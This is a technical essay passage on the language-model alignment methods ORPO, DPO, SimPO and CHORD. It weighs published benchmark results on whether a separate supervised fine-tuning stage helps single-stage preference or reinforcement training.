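Zephyr β is a stronger comparison for ORPO than the Phi-2 baselines. Its developers also started from Mistral-7B, but ran SFT on UltraChat before DPO on UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-β scored 1.21 points higher than Zephyr β on AlpacaEval 2.0. Each score has a standard error of nearly one point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

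The data differed too. The ORPO model trained on 61,000 pairs from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, according to its model card, *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)*. The card for the other ORPO model, *Mistral-ORPO-⍺ (7B)*, lists the uncleaned version, so that model is a closer match for Zephyr β. It leads Zephyr β by only 0.34 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, trails it by 2.68 points on AlpacaEval 1.0, and scores 7.23 on MT-Bench to Zephyr β's 7.34.

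ORPO therefore roughly tied with a good two-stage model, without UltraChat and with only one epoch of training. It also needs two forward passes per pair where standard DPO needs four, because it has no reference model.

The Mistral-7B comparison lacks a baseline trained with SFT on the preferred UltraFeedback answers alone. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, most of the training signal came from those answers, so that baseline might have scored nearly as well as the ORPO model. The OPT results suggest that the penalty helps, but those runs used different models and schedules.

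### Whether ORPO works better after SFT

Meng and colleagues tested ORPO against other preference methods, including their own, SimPO, which uses no reference policy and no SFT loss. They write in a footnote that ORPO gave better results from SFT checkpoints than from base models, but they give no scores for the comparison. These are their AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for length, in percent:

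| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3 8B after SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

The first ORPO score probably doesn't come from a model that started from SFT. Without the length adjustment, it is 12.2%, the same as Mistral-ORPO-β's published score. The team's collection of released models, princeton-nlp's *SimPO*, also has a Mistral model trained from the SFT checkpoint for every method in the comparison except ORPO, though it has ORPO models for the other three starting points. Meng and colleagues therefore seem to have used Mistral-ORPO-β itself, which never had a separate SFT stage.

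If so, the first row compares single-stage ORPO with two-stage DPO, and their scores are close, at 14.7% and 15.1%. Reporting the single-stage result would also be a strange choice if ORPO had done better from the SFT version of Mistral. The footnote may still be right about Llama-3, but we can't tell how large the benefit was without a score for ORPO from the Llama-3 base model.

Even a clear benefit from running ORPO on an SFT checkpoint would be hard to interpret. The SFT checkpoints had already trained on UltraChat's 200,000 dialogues, so the benefit could come from the extra example answers, the separate stage, or both. Isolating the effect of the separate stage would require SFT on only the preferred answers that ORPO also trains on.

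On Llama-3 8B, ORPO finished 6 points behind DPO. Both started from the same checkpoint, so differences in initial coverage can't explain the gap. The cause is more likely the loss. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, show that when the preferred answer is already slightly more likely, ORPO's preference term is close to

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

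This is DPO with averaging over tokens, no reference policy and a scale that depends on the rejected answer. SimPO has the same form with a fixed scale and a target margin. In the earlier example, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.243, compared with 0.251 for ORPO's exact term. The preference terms in ORPO and SimPO are therefore similar, but SimPO gives its term full weight, while ORPO gives its term a small weight and adds it to an SFT loss. After SFT, that loss may mostly repeat what the model has already learned.

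The SFT term seems to protect some abilities. Meng and colleagues found that nearly every method except ORPO lowered GSM8K scores in at least one setting, and they attributed ORPO's stability largely to its SFT loss.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) argues for separating the stages again. Its reasoning starts from the fact that ORPO's preference term already contains the SFT loss, which is visible when one expands the term as

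$$-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\big(1-P_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)+\log\big(\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The paper hypothesizes that ORPO would work better if ordinary SFT came first, followed by training on the preference term alone. It proposes the same change for ASFT, a similar single-stage method.

The expansion does not make the two losses interchangeable. The three parts in the example are 1.204, −0.357 and −0.272, so the last two cancel about half of the first. The preference term alone can also improve when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as it did when the probabilities fell to 0.10 and 0.02. Dropping the explicit SFT loss is therefore riskier on a base model than after a separate SFT stage.

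The closest controlled test of a merged loss on a base model is the CPO comparison by Saeidi and colleagues. Running SFT before CPO lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K. Evidently, a separate SFT stage on unsuitable examples can hurt performance even when the later loss includes SFT.

### Merging SFT with reinforcement learning

More recent methods merge SFT with reinforcement learning instead of a preference loss. CHORD, a 2025 method, minimizes a weighted sum of the SFT and GRPO losses and adjusts the weights during training. The model imitates example answers and learns from its own attempts in the same run, so it can still learn from the examples when every attempt fails.

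In *AAPA*, Qian, An and colleagues (2025) compared CHORD with the usual order on instruction-following prompts, each with a program that checks the answer. The table's average covers twelve benchmarks, most of them on other subjects. All scores are percentages.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B, instructions | Qwen3-0.6B, average | Qwen3-4B, instructions | Qwen3-4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.62 | 40.81 | 80.10 | 62.52 |
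| GRPO only | 74.09 | 40.93 | 86.90 | 68.11 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 77.40 | 42.56 | 89.75 | 65.75 |
| CHORD | 73.52 | 41.19 | 86.97 | 69.30 |

SFT followed by GRPO, as two separate stages, gave the best instruction following at both model sizes. CHORD had the best overall average on the larger model, mainly because the separate SFT stage had hurt other abilities. In mathematics, CHORD scored 67.67% and SFT followed by GRPO scored 59.40%. Merging the stages may therefore limit the damage from SFT, but the model may learn the skill in the examples less well.

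These models are probably not base models, since the larger one already scored 80.10% on instruction following before this training. If a true base model rarely produced an answer that passed the checks, the SFT part of the loss would matter more, and the results could be quite different.

### What a merged loss reveals about coverage

ORPO still trains on example answers, so it directly raises the probability of each preferred answer, however unlikely the base model was to write it. Mistral-ORPO's success is therefore not evidence that Mistral-7B already had a good chance of writing helpful answers.

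ORPO is better evidence about why DPO struggles on base models. Unlike DPO's loss, ORPO's SFT term lowers the probability of continuations that are not answers, even if no preference pair contains them. It also makes the model more likely to stop at the end of a good answer, and the penalty on rejected answers is too weak to cancel much of this effect. These are plausible reasons why ORPO works without a separate SFT stage, though Hong and colleagues did not test them individually.

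ORPO may also leave a model with less varied answers. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 questions and measured how similar the answers to the same question were, with 1 meaning identical. For Phi-2, the average was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after SFT and DPO. Less variety could be a problem for later reinforcement learning, because repeated attempts would be less likely to include a different approach. But the Phi-2 DPO model was so weak that some of its variety may have come from bad answers, and similarity between answers does not measure pass@k.
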